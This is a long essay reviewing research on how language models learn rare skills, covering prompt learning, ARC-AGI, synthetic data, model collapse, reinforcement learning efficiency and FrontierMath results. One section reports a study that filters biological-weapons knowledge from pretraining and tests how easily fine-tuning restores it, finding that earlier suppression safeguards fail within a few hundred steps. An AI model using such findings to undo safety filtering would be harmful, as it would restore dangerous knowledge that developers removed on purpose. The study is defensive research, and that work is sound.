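GPT-4 could undo a shift of one place 82% of the time. In principle it could have undone a shift of two by doing this twice, but it didn't reliably combine the two steps into an answer. The intermediate text would have been gibberish, and GPT-4 had trouble producing unlikely text. On one cipher it was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one.

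Reasoning models are much better at this. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview of OpenAI's o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. Its scores on the common and rare versions were similar in all five pairs. For joining letters, it scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one.

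These near-perfect scores could hide a remaining difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the hidden message was an unlikely piece of text, o1 decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and letter-joining tasks than on the common ones, though token use hardly differed for the other three pairs.

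By working in steps, o1 built most of the rare variants from common operations, with some extra computation. The variants were easy to build this way, and o1 is now two years old, so these results are weak evidence of how current models handle harder cases.

### Learning from the prompt

A model can also pick up a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. This might be real learning, or the model might only be using the prompt to select a skill it already has. The amount of information in the prompt is a rough guide to which. Ten examples with yes-or-no answers carry at most ten bits, which is enough to single out one of about 1,000 tasks the model already knows, but not to specify a new procedure that takes 1,000 bits to describe. A manual contains far more information, so a model could in principle learn something entirely new from it.

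The shift ciphers are an early sign that fully describing a task may not be enough for a model to do it. McCoy and colleagues told the models which shift to use and showed them an example, but GPT-4 failed on most shifts.

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) tried a harder version of this test on newer models. They asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to solve 80 programming problems in languages that hobbyists invented to be strange. A Whitespace program consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program looks like a play script. The code-sharing site GitHub has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many public projects in Python as in these languages.

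The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the rare languages, no model solved more than about 11%, although every prompt included the language's documentation. Adding three solved examples hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, but the gain calculated from the scores they list is only about a quarter of a point. In an earlier study they cite, however, examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language based on Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples may help more when they connect a new task to something the model already knows.

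Rarity is only part of the explanation, because the inventors of these languages also made them hard to use. The best score was 11% in Befunge-98, which has 86 projects, and 6% in Brainfuck, which has 2,028. No model solved any problems in Whitespace, which has 125. If rarity were the main cause, the best score would be highest in Brainfuck and lowest in Befunge-98.

The tools available to a model also matter a great deal. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming* describes tests of six coding agents (models that can edit files and run programs) on four of the same languages. The best and worst agents' scores differed by 88 percentage points, so the best must have scored at least 88%. The strongest agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, often wrote Python programs to generate code in the rare language instead of writing it themselves.

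This is a practical form of transfer, since an agent can use its skill in Python in place of skill in a language it hardly knows. It depends on whether the task can be translated into something common and whether the agent can run and check the result. A computer can check a program within seconds, but there is no such test for a new argument in philosophy.

### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI tests in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In the original version, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Current models have almost mastered this version. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), and OpenAI reports 98.5% for its own model in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

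Each puzzle has a new rule, so a model that solves it has worked out that rule from a handful of examples. But the format has been public for seven years, and developers could have trained their models on any number of similar puzzles. A high score can therefore reflect extensive training in finding rules of this kind.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, makes such practice harder to rely on. It consists of small games that players have to figure out by playing them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the test as combining novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. People can solve all the games. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April), *Claude Opus 5*, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

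| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, passing information to the model and carrying out its moves. The foundation uses the same standard harness for every company's models and treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The second harness adds OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context during a long game. The Next Web notes in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026) that the two scores date from the same day, so the difference isn't progress over time.

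Most of Astra's failures on the standard harness didn't come from an inability to work out the games, since the same model succeeded at nearly all of them with different software around it. That software most likely helped by managing the model's context better, because a model that loses track of what it has already tried can't build on it. This result doesn't show how much other models would gain from similar software, so 99.9% isn't comparable with the score for Opus 5.

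The two scores also don't show where Astra's ability came from. If it can work out an unfamiliar game by playing it, how often that game appears in the training data hardly matters, which is an exception to the counting argument. But the general skill of exploring a game and testing guesses about its rules may have taken a great deal of training, perhaps on games much like these. Records of play could help researchers determine how a model reaches its answers. ARC Prize wrote out a correct strategy for each public game and had AI coding tools compare it with the recorded reasoning of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. To find out what Astra had already learned before playing the games, researchers would also need to know what its training contained.

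## What it takes to supply rare examples: curation, synthetic text and reinforcement learning

When a model can't build a rare skill from common ones, it needs training on the skill itself. A developer can select text that exercises the skill, have another model write more of it, or use reinforcement learning to reward successful attempts. These methods differ considerably in cost. Reinforcement learning works only if the model already succeeds sometimes.

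### Changing the mixture

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how much rare material a model needs. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems written by a program. The program could vary the number of operations in a problem and put the same calculation in different settings, such as a zoo or a school. In pretraining, the models saw problems of 2 to 20 operations in a common setting but only two-operation problems in a rare one. They varied the rare setting's share of the text, then gave every model the same reinforcement learning on problems from both settings.

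Reinforcement learning failed to teach the rare setting when it made up none of the pretraining text, or 0.1%. When it made up 1%, the models learned it well, including problems with 20 operations. The pretraining text contained no long problems in the rare setting, so very simple examples were enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

If the shares refer to tokens, 0.1% is still ten million tokens, so the models failed despite many exposures, much as Gu and colleagues' models did below their mixing thresholds. A developer also can't give a 1% share to more than 100 subjects. But these models were tiny, and larger ones probably need a smaller share.

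### Removing a subject from the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the reverse test, aiming to make openly released models safer by keeping knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of them. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without the related biology, and tested them on harmless questions that experts wrote as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

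The researchers used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then used the list to find documents to delete. In the main part of pretraining, 8.4% of documents contained at least two of these terms, and the researchers deleted them all. In one version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the final 50 billion tokens and cleared almost half. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

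Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate what a model knows. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss in other subjects or in common sense.

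The filtered models still answered well when given the summary of a paper that contained the answer. They had evidently learned to read scientific passages from the rest of the training text, but they had not learned the missing facts from it.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the 24,453 documents twice, using about 300 million tokens in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. Earlier safeguards, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, usually fail within a few hundred steps. The suppression method they used for comparison soon failed even when they trained the model on unrelated Wikipedia articles, but training on those articles did not restore the filtered models' knowledge. A model seems to need only a little training to recover suppressed knowledge, whereas it has to learn missing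 knowledge from the beginning.

If the deleted documents were of average length, the filter removed about 42 billion tokens from the main part of pretraining. The retraining used less than 1% as much text, although much of what the filter deleted was probably irrelevant to the test. Retraining needed little computing power, with each run taking about 17 hours on two processors. Good text was more expensive. The documents and test questions cost over $200,000, according to their creators.

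These results come from fairly weak models, which O'Brien and colleagues trained only until the unfiltered version got half of the standard test right. A stronger model might work out more of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Filtering also seems less effective against general tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining and found that some of the models were easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise knowledge because only a small number of documents contain it.

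### Rewriting a small source many times

A developer may find the right text but have too little of it. For example, a new area of mathematics might fill only a few textbooks. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) expanded a small source of 265 articles and short books (1.3 million tokens in total) by having GPT-4 write about it at length. They tested what models had learned with 4,609 multiple-choice questions.

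Yang and colleagues' method, EntiGraph, uses GPT-4 to list the people, places and ideas in a document. GPT-4 then takes two or three of these at a time and explains how they are related in that document. This produced 455 million tokens of text, 350 times the length of the source. The researchers continued training Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, on this text.

| Model | Access to the source while answering | Correct answers |
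|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 trained on the synthetic text | None | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 | Search tool | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 trained on the synthetic text | Search tool | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 | None | 51.3% |
| GPT-4 | Whole document | 86.1% |

Training on the synthetic text gave Llama 3 about 80% of the benefit of searching the source. Training on several repetitions of the source made the model worse. Simple paraphrases did worse than EntiGraph's text, and adding more helped so little that Yang and colleagues stopped at 38 million tokens. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which restates the study, also reports that extra paraphrases quickly become less useful.

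Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons why repeating the source failed. Heavy training on a narrow set of texts may have damaged the model's general command of English. The source also stated each fact in only one form, and a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. Paraphrasing changes the wording but mostly keeps each fact alongside the same other facts. EntiGraph's text connects each idea to many others, so each idea appears in many contexts.

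A simple mathematical model shows how much rewriting can add. Suppose that a text mentions 1,000 ideas and links each one to two others on average, at random, and that a learner memorises only the links it reads. The text contains 0.2% of all possible links. But if it links A to B and B to C, a writer can state how A relates to C. By following such chains, the writer can eventually state about 64% of all possible links, more than 300 times as many as the source. The other 36% never appear, however much the writer produces, because nothing in the source implies them.

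In the experiment, each tenfold increase in synthetic text raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, though Yang and colleagues expect the gains to level off. Some of the improvement may have come from what GPT-4 already knew, but probably not all of it, because the trained Llama model scored higher than GPT-4 did without the source.

O'Brien and colleagues had a model rewrite their biology documents with false information, hoping to make the filtered models harder to retrain. But training on these documents often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the models had become familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Better guessing is less likely to explain Yang and colleagues' results, since they also asked their model to summarise the articles from memory. Its longer summaries included more of the main points and only slightly more false claims,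 whereas longer summaries from a model trained on the source alone mostly added false claims.

### When models train on one another's output

Synthetic text can also make rare material rarer. If each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output, the models can lose the rare cases in the original distribution or drift away from it altogether. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) describes this process, known as model collapse.

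A short calculation shows why rare cases disappear first. Suppose each model learns the frequencies in its training text perfectly and writes a new text of the same length, and the next model trains only on that new text. An item that happens to be missing from one text can never return. The table gives the chance that an item has disappeared.

| Expected occurrences in the first synthetic text | Gone after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
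|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |

Real models probably lose rare items faster than this because they don't reproduce frequencies perfectly. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) notes that models tend to ignore extreme cases and move towards the average. It also reports an argument that languages with little written text may be affected earlier and more severely.

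The outcome depends largely on what happens to the real text. Theorists have proved that variety eventually disappears, however large the model, if synthetic text completely replaces the real text in each generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) confirms this loss experimentally, but finds that models of various sizes and designs avoid it when developers keep the original text and add each generation's output to it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports that researchers have also prevented collapse by adding new real data in each generation.

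Some researchers doubt that keeping the original text is enough to prevent model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that collapse can persist when real and synthetic text are mixed, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. If every generation adds as much text as the original contained, the original makes up only a tenth of the total after nine generations. Other results the paper cites suggest that real data must remain a substantial share. Developers who want to preserve rare cases therefore have good reason to keep the share of real data high, as well as to keep the original text.

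Yang and colleagues' method avoids most of this danger. GPT-4 wrote every passage with a real document in its prompt, and the researchers ran the process for only one generation and mixed ordinary text into the training data. They also deliberately chose an obscure source, whose contents became far more common in the training text than they would otherwise have been.

### Waiting for the first success

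If an attempt in reinforcement learning succeeds with probability q, the first success takes 1/q attempts on average. The table uses an assumed length of 10,000 tokens per attempt and a typical eight attempts per problem.

| Chance of success per attempt | Average attempts until the first success | Tokens written | Chance of any success in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10⁵ | 57% |
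| 1% | 100 | 10⁶ | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10⁷ | 0.8% |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 10¹⁰ | 0.0008% |

Common reinforcement learning methods compare a model's attempts at a problem and adjust the model towards the better ones. If every attempt fails, there is no better one to adjust towards. A model that makes eight attempts at each problem and succeeds once in a million attempts would therefore learn nothing from more than 99.999% of problems. Ten billion tokens is a small amount next to a training set of 3 × 10¹³ tokens, but at 10,000 tokens per attempt it would produce only one success on average.

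### How little a pass or a fail can teach

Models learn slowly from long tasks even when they succeed half the time. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information models can gain from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens can learn at most about 16 bits from each token. Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of pretraining, because the model can already predict much of each token from the preceding text.

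A pass-or-fail test provides at most one bit of information, and only at the end of the attempt. By 2025, reasoning models were writing more than 10,000 tokens on a hard mathematics problem, so they learned less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that a model uses about a million tokens to attempt a programming task that takes a person an hour or more. On these figures, pretraining provides about 30,000 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning on mathematics, and about three million times as much as reinforcement learning on these programming tasks.

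The estimate assumes one pass-or-fail mark per attempt, and the attempt lengths are rough guesses because AI companies seldom publish them. A mark provides a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. When the model succeeds 1% of the time, a mark provides 0.08 bits on average, and when it succeeds once in a million attempts, about 0.00002 bits.

These figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, and they treat all information as equally valuable. Ord points out that much of what a model learns from web text is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, while knowing whether an attempt worked is almost always useful. He suspects that the main drawback of reinforcement learning is a loss of breadth. Pretraining improved models at thousands of things nobody had in mind, whereas reinforcement learning may improve them mostly at the tasks developers choose.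 He offers this hypothesis to explain how reinforcement learning can be so successful with so little information.

As with yes-or-no examples in a prompt, a few bits of information are enough to pick out something the model can already do, but not to specify a new procedure. We should therefore expect reinforcement learning to be much better at strengthening existing abilities than at creating new ones.

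### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by measuring models' pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one set of mathematics questions, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

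An invented example with two problems shows how a model can improve on one measure and get worse on the other.

| | Original model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0.01% |
| Average score with one attempt | 11% | 45% |
| Average score with 256 attempts | 99.7% | 51% |

Training made the model far more reliable on problem A, but it now almost never solves problem B. Similarly, in one of Yue and colleagues' runs, the score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt per problem but fell with 256 attempts. Six versions of reinforcement learning gave much the same results.

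Lucky guesses could inflate the original models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. In one set, the original model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 questions they checked. The method can't separate ability from chance when k, the number of attempts, is enormous, because even random text would eventually include a correct answer. But 128 or 1,024 attempts is far too few for that to happen.

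In distillation, a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. Unlike reinforcement learning, this raised scores at every number of attempts Yue and colleagues tested. The stronger model's solutions can contain steps the weaker model would never have produced, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model only on its own solutions.

The arithmetic experiments by Zhang and colleagues help explain why other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. They pretrained a model on problems of 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning at several levels of difficulty. On problems of 2 to 10 operations, the model's score improved with one attempt but not with 128. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the original model could sometimes solve, raised the 128-attempt score on those problems and also on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the original model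 had almost never solved. A solution counted only if every step was right, so lucky guesses can't account for the gain.

Zhang and colleagues argue that Yue's team found no new abilities because pretraining already covers mathematics and programming well. Zhang's experiment left more room for improvement. On this view, reinforcement learning can extend a skill if the training problems are just beyond what the model can reliably do. The model has little to learn from much easier problems and never solves much harder ones.

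In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) distinguishes between a model lacking the individual steps of a solution and lacking the ability to combine them. In an experiment Qu cites, Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions separately, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to apply one to the result of the other. But in Qu's own tests on three small models, some that could reliably carry out every step still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest number of worked examples of the combination, they occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.

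*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports a similar condition for models partway through pretraining. Reinforcement learning extends what they can do reliably only if the model is large enough, and its training text suitable enough, to give it something to start from. These studies give good evidence that reinforcement learning can create new combinations of existing skills, but little reason to think that success-or-failure feedback alone can supply a component skill the model lacks.

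### What pretraining leaves within reach

Whether reinforcement learning has anything to work with depends on how much probability pretraining leaves on good answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, call this coverage. For a response y to a prompt x, they compare its probability in the training data, π(y|x), with the probability the model gives it, π̂(y|x). The model fails to cover the response at level N if

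π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N

The coverage error at level N is the probability that this happens for a response drawn at random from the data. If the error is small and the data contain good answers reasonably often, a user who can recognise a good answer will probably find one within a number of attempts proportional to N.

Two models can have the same prediction loss even though one has good coverage and the other has bad coverage. Suppose each loses an average of 1 bit per response more than a perfect predictor. The first gives every response half the probability it should have, so producing any given response takes only twice as many attempts. The second is perfect on 95% of responses but gives the remaining 5% about a millionth of the right probability. It loses 20 bits on each of those, which averages 1 bit over all responses, and in practice it will never produce them.

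Chen and colleagues tested models on finding routes through a network and found that coverage predicted success over many attempts better than loss did. Coverage sometimes got worse while the loss kept improving, so the model version with the lowest loss was not always the best starting point. They also proved, under certain assumptions, that coverage can be good for long answers even when small errors on each token add up to a large loss on the whole answer.

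Learning a rare answer still takes about the number of examples given by the waiting-time arithmetic. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one of which occurs with a small probability p, and a model copies the frequencies in its data. After a modest multiple of 1/p examples, the model will probably give the rare response at least half the right probability. With fewer than 1/p examples, it may never have seen the response and so give it a probability of zero. The loss is then infinite, but the coverage error is only p. Good average coverage therefore does not guarantee that the model has learned any particular rare skill, just as a low error rate does not in Valiant's theory.

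### Raising the chance of success

Developers can make successes more common by dividing a task into stages and rewarding the model for each stage it passes. Suppose a task has six stages, each depending on the one before, and the model passes any new stage 10% of the time. At first, it completes the whole task once in a million attempts, but it passes the first stage about once in ten. Once training has made that stage reliable, it passes the second about once in ten attempts, and so on. The model then needs only about 60 attempts to pass every stage for the first time, plus the practice needed to make each one reliable.

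Graded difficulty works the same way, with easier problems in place of partial credit. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to choose problems that a model fails on one attempt but solves within k attempts, and to repeat the selection as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds help from a teacher. The researchers use repeated attempts to find the limit of a model's ability, give it guidance on problems near or beyond that limit, and then apply reinforcement learning. This raised scores for models from three families, both with one attempt and with 256. The guidance gives the model information it lacked, so the result fits Yue and colleagues' findings on distillation.

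Giving partial credit requires a reliable way to grade unfinished work. Zhang and colleagues could check every step because a program had generated the problems. They found that rewarding correct steps improved accuracy and made models less likely to reach the right answer by invalid means. Most real tasks have no such record of the correct steps. Even where a sensible detailed score exists, Ord doubts that a model would learn more than a few useful bits per attempt from it.

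Ordinary text prediction can therefore be a more efficient way to raise q from near zero. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computing power between reinforcement learning and further text prediction on problems at the edge of the model's ability. On the hardest problems, this split did 10.8% better than using all the computing power for reinforcement learning.

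## What the record since 2020 says about forecasts from scaling

In his 2021 draft questioning whether scaling makes models smarter fast enough to matter, nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate the routine language work that one could almost imagine giving to GPT-3, and people would make wonderful things with them, but they would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would more often produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but would remain weak at it compared with their other abilities, and little would come of it.

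Nostalgebraist based this on reading tens of thousands of samples from models of different sizes. Larger models went on for longer before making an absurd mistake, but their mistakes were just as absurd. In one sample, GPT-3's summary of a Harry Potter film had Dumbledore die and later turn up alive in the hospital. Nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 would still make mistakes like this, but a little less often.

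By the time he published the draft in November 2021, he no longer fully endorsed it. For example, he had written that abilities hardly ever appear suddenly as models grow, but he then learned of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests whose organisers had shown two tasks on which scores jumped at about 100 billion parameters.

His low opinion of the models' reasoning was reasonable at the time. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* (October 2026) reports that about five years earlier, OpenAI trained a model on thousands of school arithmetic problems. The researchers were delighted when it scored 55% on a test on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%.

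### Research mathematics as a test

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's mostly private collection of original mathematics problems, which test abilities that ordinary text seldom requires. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems in Tier 4, its hardest part. Each spent a few weeks on a small research project, then turned the result into a question whose answer a program can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the hardest FrontierMath problems take a specialist several days. A model may run Python code and use up to a million tokens on each problem.

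The scores below come from henry's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026); Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*; and two news reports from The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* and *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
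|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% | Original |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems and removed another seven. This can't explain much of the overall rise, because at launch models had solved only three problems between them, at most about 10% of the 31 sound ones. The corrections and removals matter more for the jump in mid-2026. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 problems, and if all 18 were sound, it would have scored about 60% without the faulty problems. The models therefore probably improved less in those few months than the leap from 38% to 88% suggests.

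Epoch AI has published two of the remaining 43 problems and scores models on the other 41, so Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40. Henry reports that Astra solved the one problem no model had solved before, and that Epoch AI now considers the tier saturated. Epoch AI once warned on its website that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades.

A correct final answer doesn't prove that a model reasoned its way to it. The three solutions at launch relied on true assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own. His comment covers only one problem, but it describes the kind of reasoning that nostalgebraist expected to stay weak.

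OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld, so there is no sign that OpenAI's access helped that model. Withholding problems guards against memorised answers but doesn't rule out training on thousands of similar problems, which is how targeted data is supposed to work.

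### Problems that nobody had solved

More recent results include solutions to problems that had no known answer. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (August 2026), the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's announcement that an early version of Astra had settled ten open questions and that the successful searches cost roughly $2,000 in total. In October, Mint reported that an internal OpenAI model had since solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems and several hundred other problems.

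Announcements like these report successes and leave out failures. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged in August that the company had tried other major problems without success. Adamczewski and Bloom reported both successes and failures in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and gave five AI systems up to $300 per problem. A system had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Astra solved two problems, and the other four systems solved none.

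If Astra used its whole budget, each success cost about $10,000, compared with $200 in OpenAI's announcement. But Bloom picked problems for their difficulty, after AI systems had solved some of the easier ones, so 3% understates how often Astra can solve a typical open problem. Even two solutions are more than the 2021 forecast allowed for.

### What caused the improvement

Nostalgebraist was forecasting the effects of making text-prediction models larger. The models that proved him wrong about mathematics differ from those in much more than size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and mentions targeted training for professional tasks.

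A rough calculation suggests that more of the same text would not have been enough to raise the score from 5% to 97.6%. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, or about fivefold over the 14 months in the table. If developers divided that growth evenly between model size and data, they used about 2.2 times as much text. In the model of independent skills, this lets a language model learn skills 2.2 times rarer than before. Nearly all the missing skills would have had to fall within that narrow range of rarity to produce the rise in the score.

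Small gains in reliability add up over a long solution, as janus argued, but the difficulty remains. Even if every problem were a chain of equally hard, independent steps, the error rate per step would have had to fall by a factor of about 120. OpenAI may have expanded its training faster than the industry average, so this calculation is only a guide, but it suggests that models either received many more relevant examples or needed far fewer of them.

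The record therefore best fits the third view, that developers can supply rare material on purpose. According to Mint, models progressed quickly in mathematics because companies trained them on it and because its answers are either right or wrong. The record doesn't refute the first view, since nobody outside the companies knows what prediction alone would have achieved at this scale. It doesn't refute the second view either, because that view predicts slow progress on rare skills only if they stay rare in the training data.

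Part of the improvement may also come from abilities the models already had. In his draft, nostalgebraist complained that prompts are a poor test, because training a model to continue text doesn't reward it for showing what it can do. He preferred to train the model in a setting where it must use the ability to succeed, much as a researcher tests a mouse by putting food at the end of a maze. Reinforcement learning does this on a very large scale. Thezvi notes that two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, also achieved one of Astra's ten results in ordinary chats once people thought to ask.

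Epoch AI dates a speed-up in its overall index of capabilities to 2024, the year OpenAI previewed o1. That timing fits reinforcement learning as the cause, but developers were also spending more on computing power and data, so the timing alone doesn't establish the cause.

Comparing small new models with large old ones is more informative. If the small model does better, its size can't be the reason. Size also can't explain the difference in Millidge's comparison of Qwen3 and Llama 2 models of similar sizes. For leading commercial models, however, outsiders usually know the price but not the size. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) puts GPT-6.1 Sol one point below Astra on a general index, at $0.72 per task compared with $3.26 for Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol also scores four points above GPT-6 Sol at the same basic price per token.

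If the two versions of Sol are the same size, something other than size produced those four points. But we can't infer size from price alone, because price also depends on hardware and profit margins. The new version was eight points more accurate on a test of factual knowledge, and Li found that recall of obscure facts depends mainly on size, so the new version could be larger.

Model rankings also differ between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. If size alone determined ability, the larger model should lead in both. The companies' choices of data and training tasks are a likely explanation, though the models' designs may differ too.

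Testing a model on new material can show how much its score depends on having seen the older material. OpenAI tested whether models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the standard set and 39% on flaws from the previous three months, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or exposure to the older ones may have inflated the standard scores. Such exposure would not explain all of Astra's lead, because Astra is also far ahead on the new flaws.

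None of this evidence replaces a controlled experiment. In the one published on Patel's site, newer data helped more than newer training recipes, but the models were tiny and the tests were easy. To settle the matter for a leading model, a company would have to train several versions of it, changing the size, the data and the reinforcement learning one at a time. Each version would be extremely expensive, and the company would have little commercial reason to publish the results.

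### The cost of more reinforcement learning

Progress that depends on reinforcement learning could become too expensive to continue. Early increases are cheap only because reinforcement learning starts as a small share of the training bill. Suppose that share is 1%. Spending ten times as much on reinforcement learning then raises the company's total bill by only 9%. The next tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and the one after that multiplies it by more than five.

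Toby Ord, who estimated how little a model can learn from a pass-or-fail mark, has also calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already have would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Some sceptics conclude that scaling up can't make up for models' slow learning, particularly for work that leaves few records or keeps changing.

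The argument is strong against a forecast that only extends the growth in reinforcement learning. It is weaker against progress in general, because it depends on developers continuing to use the same methods with the same efficiency. Between January and September 2026, the best Tier 4 score rose from 31% to 97.6% without anything like that amount of electricity. In late 2025, some sceptics also pointed out that language models had not produced a single correct and original scientific idea. The mathematical results of 2026 have made that objection out of date, but they don't resolve the one about missing records, since mathematics has plenty of records and reliable checks.

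### Unreliable skills and missing skills

METR, a research organisation that measures tasks by how long they take people, finds that the tasks models complete 80% of the time are much shorter than those they complete half the time. Small chances of error compound over a long task, so a gap would appear even if the models had every rare skill the longer tasks require. If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute, the length it completes 80% of the time is about a third of the length it completes half the time. A model that succeeds half the time on three-hour tasks would reach 80% on tasks of just under an hour. A wider gap would suggest that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. The harder tasks could require rare skills that the model lacks, but they could also have vague instructions or a tool that keeps failing.

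Nostalgebraist made a similar point about school tests. A pupil who gets half the answers wrong may know only half the methods, or may know them all and make random mistakes. Repeated attempts can distinguish these cases, because a model that makes random mistakes will eventually succeed, while one that lacks a necessary skill will keep failing.

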